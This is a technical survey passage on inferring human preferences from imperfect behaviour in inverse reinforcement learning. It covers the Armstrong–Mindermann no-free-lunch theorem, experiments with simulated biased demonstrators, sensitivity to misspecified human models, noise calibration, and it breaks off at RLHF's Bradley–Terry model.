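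Two experts were too few to identify the discount factors in a small test problem where they could choose between a more likely reward and a larger one. For every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried, some reward function reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly, and about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors worked, both in this problem and in two others. Additional experts help because each one supplies an equation for every action in every state, but adds only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor.

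When the record of choices is short, the true horizon may not be the best one to assume. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) find that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better reward estimates, because it allows fewer policies and so reduces the risk of overfitting. They recommend learning the horizon together with the reward. The learned horizon is not a reliable measure of the person's patience, since it also depends on the amount of data.

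A person's errors can also shrink as she gains experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study agents who choose badly at first and then improve, so that either their choices approach a softmax policy or their average loss from mistakes falls towards zero. They prove that an observer can recover such a learner's preferences in some settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others.

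## Can simplicity separate values from irrationality? The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Because the model allowed only a few kinds of planner, an observer could infer that Alice gave in to temptation. But no such list covers every way people go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer can't solve this problem by allowing any planner and keeping the simplest explanation that fits a person's behavior, even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

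### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

Take a commuter who always uses the toll road when it costs $4 and never when it costs $8. Here are five of the pairs that fit:

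| Planner | Reward | The commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the road with the highest reward | −60 cents a minute, minus the toll | Dislikes delays and tolls |
| Picks the road with the lowest reward | +60 cents a minute, plus the toll | Likes delays and tolls but always defeats her own aims |
| Ignores the reward and follows the rule "toll road at $4, free road at $8" | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
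| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for following that rule, 0 for breaking it | Wants to do exactly what she does |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following that rule, 0 for breaking it | Hates everything she does |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward to the policy. The proof is short, since a planner can return that policy whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't narrow down the reward, because an unrestricted planner can contain a separate rule for every environment. If the planner is known, however, a second environment can reveal the reward.

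A Bayesian observer has the same problem, because the likelihood of a reward depends on how probable each planner is. Suppose the observer considers all planners equally likely. The commuter has four possible policies (either road at each of the two prices), and for any reward, a quarter of all planners produce the policy she follows. Every reward therefore has a likelihood of 1/4, so the posterior over rewards equals the prior.

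A machine that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of damage. A policy's regret is the best total reward available minus the total the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that for any policy the machine might follow, some reward function makes the policy's regret at least half the worst possible.

To see why, suppose the best policy under R earns 10 and the worst earns −10, so the worst possible regret is 20. A policy that earns 4 has a regret of 6. If the true reward is −R, the same policy earns −4 when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 14. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. A policy that maximizes R has no regret if R is the true reward, but a regret of 20 if the true reward is −R.

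### Why short explanations don't help

Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that the last three pairs in the table, which they call degenerate, are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

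Given a program for any compatible pair, a programmer can produce the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. Given a program for the policy, the same programmer can produce a degenerate pair by adding "ignore the reward and do this" or "give a reward of 1 for doing this". So

length of the policy ≤ length of any compatible pair + a few lines

length of a degenerate pair ≤ length of the policy + a few lines

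Together, these mean that a degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, however complicated the person is.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds little complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Applying the reversed planner to the reversed reward gives −p(−R) = p(R), which is the original policy. The second commuter in the table is the reverse of the first.

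With softmax choice, this is the sign symmetry that can trap an MCMC walk: (−β, −w) predicts the same choices as (β, w). The symmetry also holds for decisions with later consequences. If every soft Q-value changes sign along with β, the log-sum formula becomes

V′(s) = −(1/β) log [sum of exp(βQ(s, a))] = −V(s)

The values change sign too, so the soft Bellman equation still holds. (With hard Q-values, the maximum must also become a minimum.) Most observers assume without comment that β is positive, but no record of choices can justify that assumption.

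Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalizing programs that take a long time to run, but the planner that ignores the reward takes no longer than the policy, so the penalty doesn't rule it out. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three degenerate pairs. But an explanation could still combine those pairs, for example if the commuter wants nothing on weekdays and at weekends wants to do exactly what she does.

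### Is the true explanation among the simplest?

To show from these results that Occam's razor favors a wrong explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so a true pair 20 bits shorter than a rival would be about a million times as probable. They conjecture that the true pair is longer and argue for this informally. By the true pair they mean one that matches human judgments about rationality, and they think that formally defining it would probably already solve the problem.

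Armstrong and Mindermann argue that biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of this effect for each product. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and change their minds when someone argues with them. Specifying one set of judgments therefore takes information that isn't in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes without finding one.

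Daniel Kokotajlo has defended Occam's razor against these arguments. He agrees that the true pair may be very complicated, but says the relevant question is whether anything shorter produces the same policy. If people work by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for the policy may contain that planner and reward. A degenerate pair would then have to include the same program plus a few extra lines, so it would be longer than the true pair.

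He also compares the problem with physics, where a theory combines laws with initial conditions. A degenerate theory could start with an empty universe and a single law listing everything that ever happens, or it could put the whole list into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong replies to the comparison with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it hardly matters to a physicist which is true, but two sets of preferences that predict identical behaviour can require opposite actions from a machine that is trying to help. This shows why mistakes about preferences do more harm, but it doesn't show that using the razor will lead to them.

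His other reply, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that preferences and biases together contain more information than the policy. An observer could use the true pair to calculate how much the person loses by each choice. The degenerate pairs give only trivial answers, with no losses for the first two and the same loss at every step for the third. But Kokotajlo's point also applies here, because the extra information adds no complexity if the shortest program for the policy already computes it.

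The conjecture remains unproved, and whether it is true depends on how the brain works. If wants and plans are thoroughly mixed in the brain, the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably won't contain a separate part for each.

A program that chooses the commuter's road could store a utility for each road and pick the higher, or store a cost for each and pick the lower. There is no general reason for either version to be shorter. An observer who found the second version and treated the stored numbers as rewards would get the commuter's values backwards.

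Complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a specially designed language, the true pair could be written as the single character 0. Their results apply to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as finding a maximum or flipping a sign take little code. In most uses of Occam's razor, enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But here all the explanations predict the same data, so more data never changes their relative probabilities. An observer who chose a language that favoured the right answer would, in effect, be making an assumption about human values.

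### Speech, brains and evolution

The policy in the theorem covers everything a person does, including what he says about his own mistakes. A planner that ignores rewards can produce the sentence "I should be exercising, but I'm watching television" as easily as any other, so the sentence alone doesn't show which part of his behaviour is the bias. His words become evidence about his values only if the observer assumes, often sensibly, that people are usually right about what they want and honest about it.

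Evidence from inside the head differs from behavioral evidence, because two people with the same policy may have different brains. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls with a full house. Only one hand can beat hers, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

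Both explanations predict the call, but if she were a computer program, an observer could tell them apart by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. This works as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A brain has no labels, so the observer would need a theory of which activity represents a goal and which represents a belief.

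Evolutionary history shows clearly what brains were selected for, but this differs from what people value. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote in 2015 that any principled account of what the brain optimizes would most likely arrive at something like reproductive success. Someone who uses contraception presumably doesn't want a machine to treat that choice as a mistake and correct it.

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He thinks that preferences are an interpretation people place on an agent, not a fact about the world. He writes that a superintelligent AI with perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude that humans are fully rational, and "It would not be wrong." The theorem alone doesn't support this. It shows that we can't infer what someone wants from their behaviour, but the poker player's motive may still be a fact about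 her brain.

### Normative assumptions

Christiano described the underlying difficulty before the theorem appeared. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even with complete information about the person's behaviour.

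Making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't help here. A perfect model of a person lets a machine imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than her, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano considered the model of her errors "the main affair". Simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that they would suffice for designing a city or running a company.

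To separate values from irrationality, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from observation. A positive β is one example, and the short list of biases that Evans and colleagues used is another. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data.

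Advertising shows why these assumptions matter in practice. Suppose a system shows people a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. They may be rational and now want the product, or they may want what they always wanted and have been manipulated into acting against it. Both explanations fit the sales figures, but a system that accepts the first will conclude that it is giving people what they want and show them more manipulative advertisements.

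### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated how few assumptions an observer needs. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The observer can train the network on known rewards, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's output matches the observed behaviour.

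Their first assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so they used a single network for all tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.
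- The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The researchers trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000.

They tested both versions on simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares. One agent was optimal and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that overestimated or underestimated how likely their moves were to succeed. Six more were noisy versions of these, which chose by softmax. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned perfectly with it and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a share of the maximum. These are the averages:

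| Observer's method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, neither further assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate a softmax agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
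| Exact planner, near-optimal agent assumed | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The first row illustrates the theorem. Without either further assumption, the inferred rewards were about as useful as random ones. Yet this version predicted behaviour best when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version with a near-optimal start, so choosing a method by its predictive accuracy would have selected the one with useless rewards. The network and the rewards had adapted to each other, so together they described the behaviour well, but the rewards were meaningless on their own.

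Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, mainly because it worked for both noisy and noiseless agents. But for all five noiseless biased agents, an exact planner that wrongly assumed near-optimal behaviour did better than either learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the errors from approximating planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it.

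The test also didn't require the observer to understand an agent's bias very well. Rohin Shah told Filan (2020), in a podcast interview, that success depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased agent that eventually reaches that square still reveals where it is. The agents were all simulated, and each had one fixed bias across thousands of tasks. Real people may have different biases in different tasks, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that such methods also assume a person's behaviour doesn't change over time.

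Shah was surprised that knowing thousands of rewards helped so little. By 2020 he doubted that a machine could safely learn a reward function from behaviour alone and then maximize it. He expected a useful assistant to rely much more on reading, asking questions and checking its plans with people.

Known rewards are hard to obtain for real people. Filan suggested paying them in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does and so should be worth twice as much. This works only for people who maximize expected utility, which is itself an assumption about the planner. Economists use known rewards in a similar way, as in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe.

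Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the theorem and do not model the planner. They train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using tasks in which the reward is known. On the grids from the 2019 study, this recovered nearly all the available reward for every type of agent. In a simulated robotics task, the observed arm only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the arm made no progress.

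The network can also learn to interpret consistently wrong behaviour, such as an arm always reaching for a point some distance from its goal. Known rewards thus supply the information that, by the theorem, behaviour and simplicity alone can't provide. But the training behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the behaviour the network will later interpret. Schwarzer and colleagues took the known rewards from a simulator, and no comparable source exists for what people want from their lives.

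An observer might also learn more by changing the person's situation. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and an AI system that sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user mistakes 40% of failures for successes. The option seems to her to succeed 70% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often. Three kinds of classifier, given up to 800 choices per user, could not tell the two users apart, but an observer who also saw the outcomes could.

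A user with confirmation bias discounts failures more the surer she is that an option is good. The system can test for this bias by deliberately making her favourite option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, but a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two almost completely. The test can be useless for detecting simpler biases. A user who overlooks some of her successes but always recognizes a failure reacts to forced failures exactly as her unbiased counterpart does.

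The theorem still applies when we intervene, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already includes what the person would do after any number of forced failures. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two types of user. They warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes to test people.

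## Simulated biased demonstrators: the cost of assuming the wrong chooser

Nobody knows a real person's true utility weights, so an observer can rarely check an inference about them. With simulated demonstrators, researchers choose both the reward and the bias, so they can measure how close the observer's inference is to the true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated demonstrators to find out how much an observer can learn from a biased demonstrator when the observer knows the bias, and how inaccurate the inference becomes when the observer assumes softmax instead.

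### Changing one part of the plan

For a perfect planner, the value of a state satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation:

V(s) = the highest, over all actions, of the average of r + γV(s′)

Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation:

| Bias | Change |
|---|---|
| Softmax noise | A softmax-weighted average replaces the highest value, and actions follow the softmax rule |
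| Illusion of control | Each transition probability P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | P becomes P × exp(ω(r + γV)), rescaled in the same way |
| Loss aversion | A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size as −c × log(1 + r) |
| Attention to extremes | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces r + γV |
| Myopia | A smaller γ, or a plan that stops after h steps |
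| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

For example, an optimist with ω = 3.16 who faces two equally likely outcomes, one worth 1 more than the other, believes she has a 96% chance of getting the better one.

They first tested these demonstrators on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact posterior. The error measure was log loss, the average of −log(the probability the observer gives to the true reward). It is 0 for an observer who is certain of the truth and log 64, or 4.16, for one who has learned nothing.

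### When a known bias helps

When the observer knew the bias, every type except loss aversion had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than perfect planning. With 30 steps, optimism at ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the "illusion of control" at n = 0.1 and softmax noise at β = 10. (Despite the name, an n below 1 describes too little faith in one's control, since it makes all possible outcomes look about equally likely.) These were the best settings of each bias, and many others made inference worse, so the experiment shows that a bias can be informative but doesn't show that people's biases usually are.

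Perfect planners can be uninformative because they do the same thing under many different rewards, just as the perfectly consistent commuter would pay $4 whether a minute was worth 41 cents or $41 to her. One of the paper's examples is a grid of 25 squares with holes to avoid and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. If one reward is worth 4, a perfect planner goes around a hole to reach it whether the other is worth 0 or 1. A myopic demonstrator who looks five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer who knows she is myopic can tell the two cases apart.

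The driving task works the same way. A driver wants to merge into a lane that contains two slower cars, and the observer wants to know which of four weights she puts on maintaining her speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars whatever that weight is. One who plans only three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if the weight is large enough.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (1.386 for a pure guess) | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Share of best possible return |
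|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 98% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 86% |

A log loss of 0.69 is about what remains when an observer has narrowed four equally likely weights to two. The last two columns come from a different method that searches for a single best set of weights. The researchers started that search at the true weights, but with the seven-step driver it still drifted far from them.

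### When the observer assumes softmax

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume softmax choice with β = 10, whatever the demonstrator's real bias. This harmed inference far more than any of the biases had when the observer knew about them. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

Their myopic gridworld shows that observing someone can be worse than not observing her. For a numerical example, we can reduce the grid to one choice between a near reward, three steps away, and a far reward, seven steps away, with γ = 0.99 and moves that never fail. Each reward can be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the observer considers all 25 combinations equally likely. The near reward is actually worth 1 and the far one 4. The myopic demonstrator sees only five steps ahead, so she walks to the near reward.

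| Observer's assumption | Probability given to the true rewards after the walk |
|---|---|
| None (keeps the prior) | 4% |
| She sees five steps ahead | 4.4% |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 3.4% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.5% |
| Softmax, β = 10 | about 1 in 13 trillion |

With β = 10, the observer becomes more than 99.99% sure that the near reward is worth at least as much as the far one. The log loss is 30, compared with 3.2 for the prior.

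Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes like this one can dominate an average. This helps explain why the result looks so much worse than that of Shah and colleagues (2019), who found that wrongly assuming near-optimal planning did little harm when the agents were noiseless. They scored only the resulting plan, which can be good even when most of the inferred rewards are wrong.

An inexact model of the bias could still help. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed softmax. So did an observer who mistook one kind of myopia for the other, assuming a low γ when the demonstrator stopped planning after h steps.

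### How far a small modelling error can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

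In the worst case, even a nearly correct model of the demonstrator can lead to a badly wrong inference. For any assumed model and any finite record of actions chosen from a continuous range, they construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the model in every state, but whose record produces more than half the largest possible squared error. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown weight θ says whether she likes low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). She likes low numbers, but a quirk multiplies the probability density by a billion in a tiny interval around 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the observer concludes that she likes high numbers.

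The interval can be so narrow that she would still hardly ever choose a number in it. The construction therefore depends on a bias that happens to coincide exactly with the recorded actions, and a longer, more typical record would reveal that bias.

Under two conditions, Hong and colleagues prove a much more favourable result:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is an average over the states the demonstrator visits, given her true weights. The first condition is that only one set of weights fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the weights, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

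With unlimited data, the observer picks the weights with the highest average log-likelihood under the assumed model. The true weights score lower, but the shortfall can't exceed the divergence. If the average log-likelihood curves downwards from its peak with a curvature of at least c, the shortfall is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true weights and the chosen ones. A small divergence therefore means that the chosen weights are close to the true ones. This version of the argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, where the observer can check it.

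For the commuter's two roads, the curvature with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of taking the toll road. Suppose some unmodelled bias makes her take it slightly less often than softmax predicts from her true weights:

| Softmax predicts | She actually takes it | Divergence | Error in log-odds allowed by the bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 70% | 0.0022 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
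| 99% | 98% | 0.0039 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The one-percentage-point bias does more harm than the three-point bias because the curve is much flatter for a chooser who is nearly always consistent.

The curvature condition rules out actions that become less likely as a reward grows and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up can't tell whether θ is below 4 or above 6.

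They also bound the divergence itself in terms of the demonstrator's mistakes about γ or the transition probabilities, but these bounds are too loose to use as estimates. For example, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the bound for transition probabilities multiplies the error by 75,000.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. They also collected landings from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the reward estimates improved. However, each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and a real effort to improve a model of people may not move so directly towards how they actually behave.

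### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the observer has unlimited data and ask which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator still lead to an acceptable inferred reward. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while their looser one requires only that both rewards have the same best policies.

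The strict standard allows an observer who assumes softmax to be wrong about β but nothing else. A wrong β multiplies all inferred differences in Q-values by the same positive number, which preserves their order. This scale ambiguity is harmless here because the observer isn't comparing people.

By the looser standard, many more mistakes are harmless, because the demonstrator only needs to take the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. Fixed slips and probit noise both meet this requirement, so the shape of the noise doesn't matter to an observer with unlimited data who only wants the best policy. A naive hyperbolic discounter who usually gives in at the donut shop does not meet the requirement. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes perfect maximization, no mistake about the demonstrator is guaranteed to be harmless.

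Mistakes about the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities can change even which policies are best. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a very small mistake of this kind would have a small effect, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If γ is wrong by any amount, no bound tighter than 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed, and rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common.

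The cause is the shaping bonus, γ₁h(s′) − h(s), which cancels out over time if the discount factor is γ₁, as the observer assumes. If the demonstrator's discount factor is really γ₂, that bonus equals

[γ₂h(s′) − h(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)h(s′)

The part in brackets still cancels, but the rest is a false reward for reaching s′. If γ is wrong by 0.001, an h of 10 gives a false reward of only 0.01, but an h of 10,000 gives a false reward of 10, which may be larger than all the real rewards. The theorem covers every possible reward function, so h can be any size.

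This doesn't contradict the linear bound, because requiring a single best-fitting set of weights rules out such bonuses. Skalse and Abate object that this requirement rarely holds in practice. They also criticize measuring error by the distance between weights, since a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. An observer who estimates a few weights on known features, or has a strong prior against huge rewards, is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe. An observer who allows a separate reward for every action in every state has more reason to worry about the 2024 result, though its proof doesn't establish how often large errors occur. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from later that year, collects these results and notes that little research has examined how much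 misspecification IRL can tolerate.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the chooser considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. An observer who thinks she also saw the cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. They prove that such mistakes cancel out on average if the chooser would have picked the same option from the list she considered and the list the observer assumes, and if the reverse mix-up of the two lists is equally likely. The largest errors in their simulations occurred when the observer's list included a better option that the chooser had never considered and left out others that she had considered.

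### Misjudging the noise

A wrong β matters a great deal when the observer has seen only a few choices, but it is harmless with unlimited choices from a softmax chooser. In the myopic walker example, the observer who assumed a β of 0.1 stayed close to the prior, and the one who assumed 10 assigned the truth almost no probability.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested the common practice of setting β to 1 for all kinds of feedback. They considered demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and decisions about when to stop a robot. Their alternative was to calibrate β by telling the person what to aim for and measuring how reliably she did it. In simulations, they fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more.

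For softmax choosers who made many errors, fitting β worked much better than setting it to 1 and almost as well as using the true value. Guessing too high was worse than guessing too low. If the chooser never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β. But if she picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βd), which quickly falls toward zero as the assumed β grows. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low guess when no good estimate is available, although at β = 0 the observer learns nothing.

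Fitting β also reduced the losses from some biases other than softmax noise, namely myopia and attention to extremes, but not from optimism. The best-fitting β for a myopic demonstrator stayed about the same across rewards, so calibration on known rewards carried over to unknown ones. For optimists, the best-fitting β varied much more. Knowing the actual bias was often far better than fitting β. The observer in the 2021 experiments always assumed β = 10, so some of the losses there probably came from overconfidence, which a lower β would have reduced.

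The noise level also affects which kind of feedback an observer should ask for. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping decisions. An observer who assumed 1 throughout overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons, and so tended to ask for the wrong kind. Even when β was the same for all three, comparisons were more informative at low values and demonstrations at high ones. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of paths, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas the observer can choose two paths that are informative to compare.

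Ghosal and colleagues ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately difficult to use. Fitting β on four of the rewards improved inference about the fifth from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people mostly got right. It helped most when the observer could choose between the two kinds of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit is in general, and fitting β this way requires known rewards, which are hard to obtain outside a laboratory.

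### Estimating the noise and the weights together

An observer who doesn't know the rewards can estimate β only by fixing the scale of the weights in some other way. In the games that Virk and colleagues studied in 2025, the observer assumes a length for the weight vector. The observer fits the log-odds of the players' moves to the differences in features, which gives the weights divided by the temperature, and then finds the temperature by scaling this result to the assumed length.

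With 10,000 observations, a true temperature of 2 and true weights of length 1, this method had an average error of 0.124. Assuming a temperature of 1 gave an error of 0.503, and assuming 4 gave 1.045. These numbers overstate the method's benefit. Halving the assumed temperature halves all the estimated weights, which by itself produces an error of 0.5, and doubling it produces an error of 1. Almost all of the error from assuming the wrong temperature was therefore in the length of the weights, which this method was given in advance. That is probably also why it did slightly better than an observer who knew the true temperature but not the length (0.140).

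Many researchers still treat the temperature as known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes it by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a known value and leaves joint estimation to future work. It warns that demonstrations from different experts or institutions may have different noise levels.

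One person's reliability can also vary from feature to feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for new demonstrations when a person seems to have neglected some features. The method gives each feature its own rationality level and assumes that the person's weights stay the same while her attention changes. For the new demonstrations, it sets a high level for the features the robot asked about and a low level for the others.

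### Demonstrators of unequal skill

When several imperfect people demonstrate a task, giving each a separate β may not be enough. Suppose a map has 20 shortcuts and each of 20 demonstrators knows a different one, so 19 of the 20 walk past any given shortcut. An observer who pools their paths and assumes softmax will conclude that the shortcuts are unattractive, and separate noise levels won't help because all the demonstrators are about equally good.

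*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise model with a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The observer keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within her limit. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards but can't bring any back. The method then picks the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor.

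They tested this on grids with 20 shortcuts, measuring how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. When each demonstrator knew one shortcut, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each successive demonstrator knew more shortcuts, and the twentieth knew them all, both methods improved, with the shortfall falling to 0.002 for the first method and 0.330 for maximum entropy IRL.

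A similar test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. Scores learned with the researchers' method ranked a perfect answer above a nearly right one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The observer still has to supply the limits. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose rules out very little. When the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the resulting policy performs.

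## Pairwise comparisons: people judging chatbot answers, and language models choosing between outcomes

Most people can pick the better of two chatbot answers, though few could write a formula for a good one. Companies that train chatbots therefore show labellers a prompt with two answers and record which one they prefer. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

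The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

This is the softmax rule with two options and β = 1, so the log-odds of choosing A are r_A − r_B. If 73% of labellers prefer A, the reward model learns a gap of 1 between the two rewards, and if they split evenly, it learns equal rewards. These gaps are correct only if all labellers share one reward function, are equally reliable on every pair, and aren't influenced by anything else, such as the order or length of the answers.

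### Two reasons for an even split

Labellers may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few of them notice. To separate these cases, Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of A over B as

η + β(R_A − R_B)

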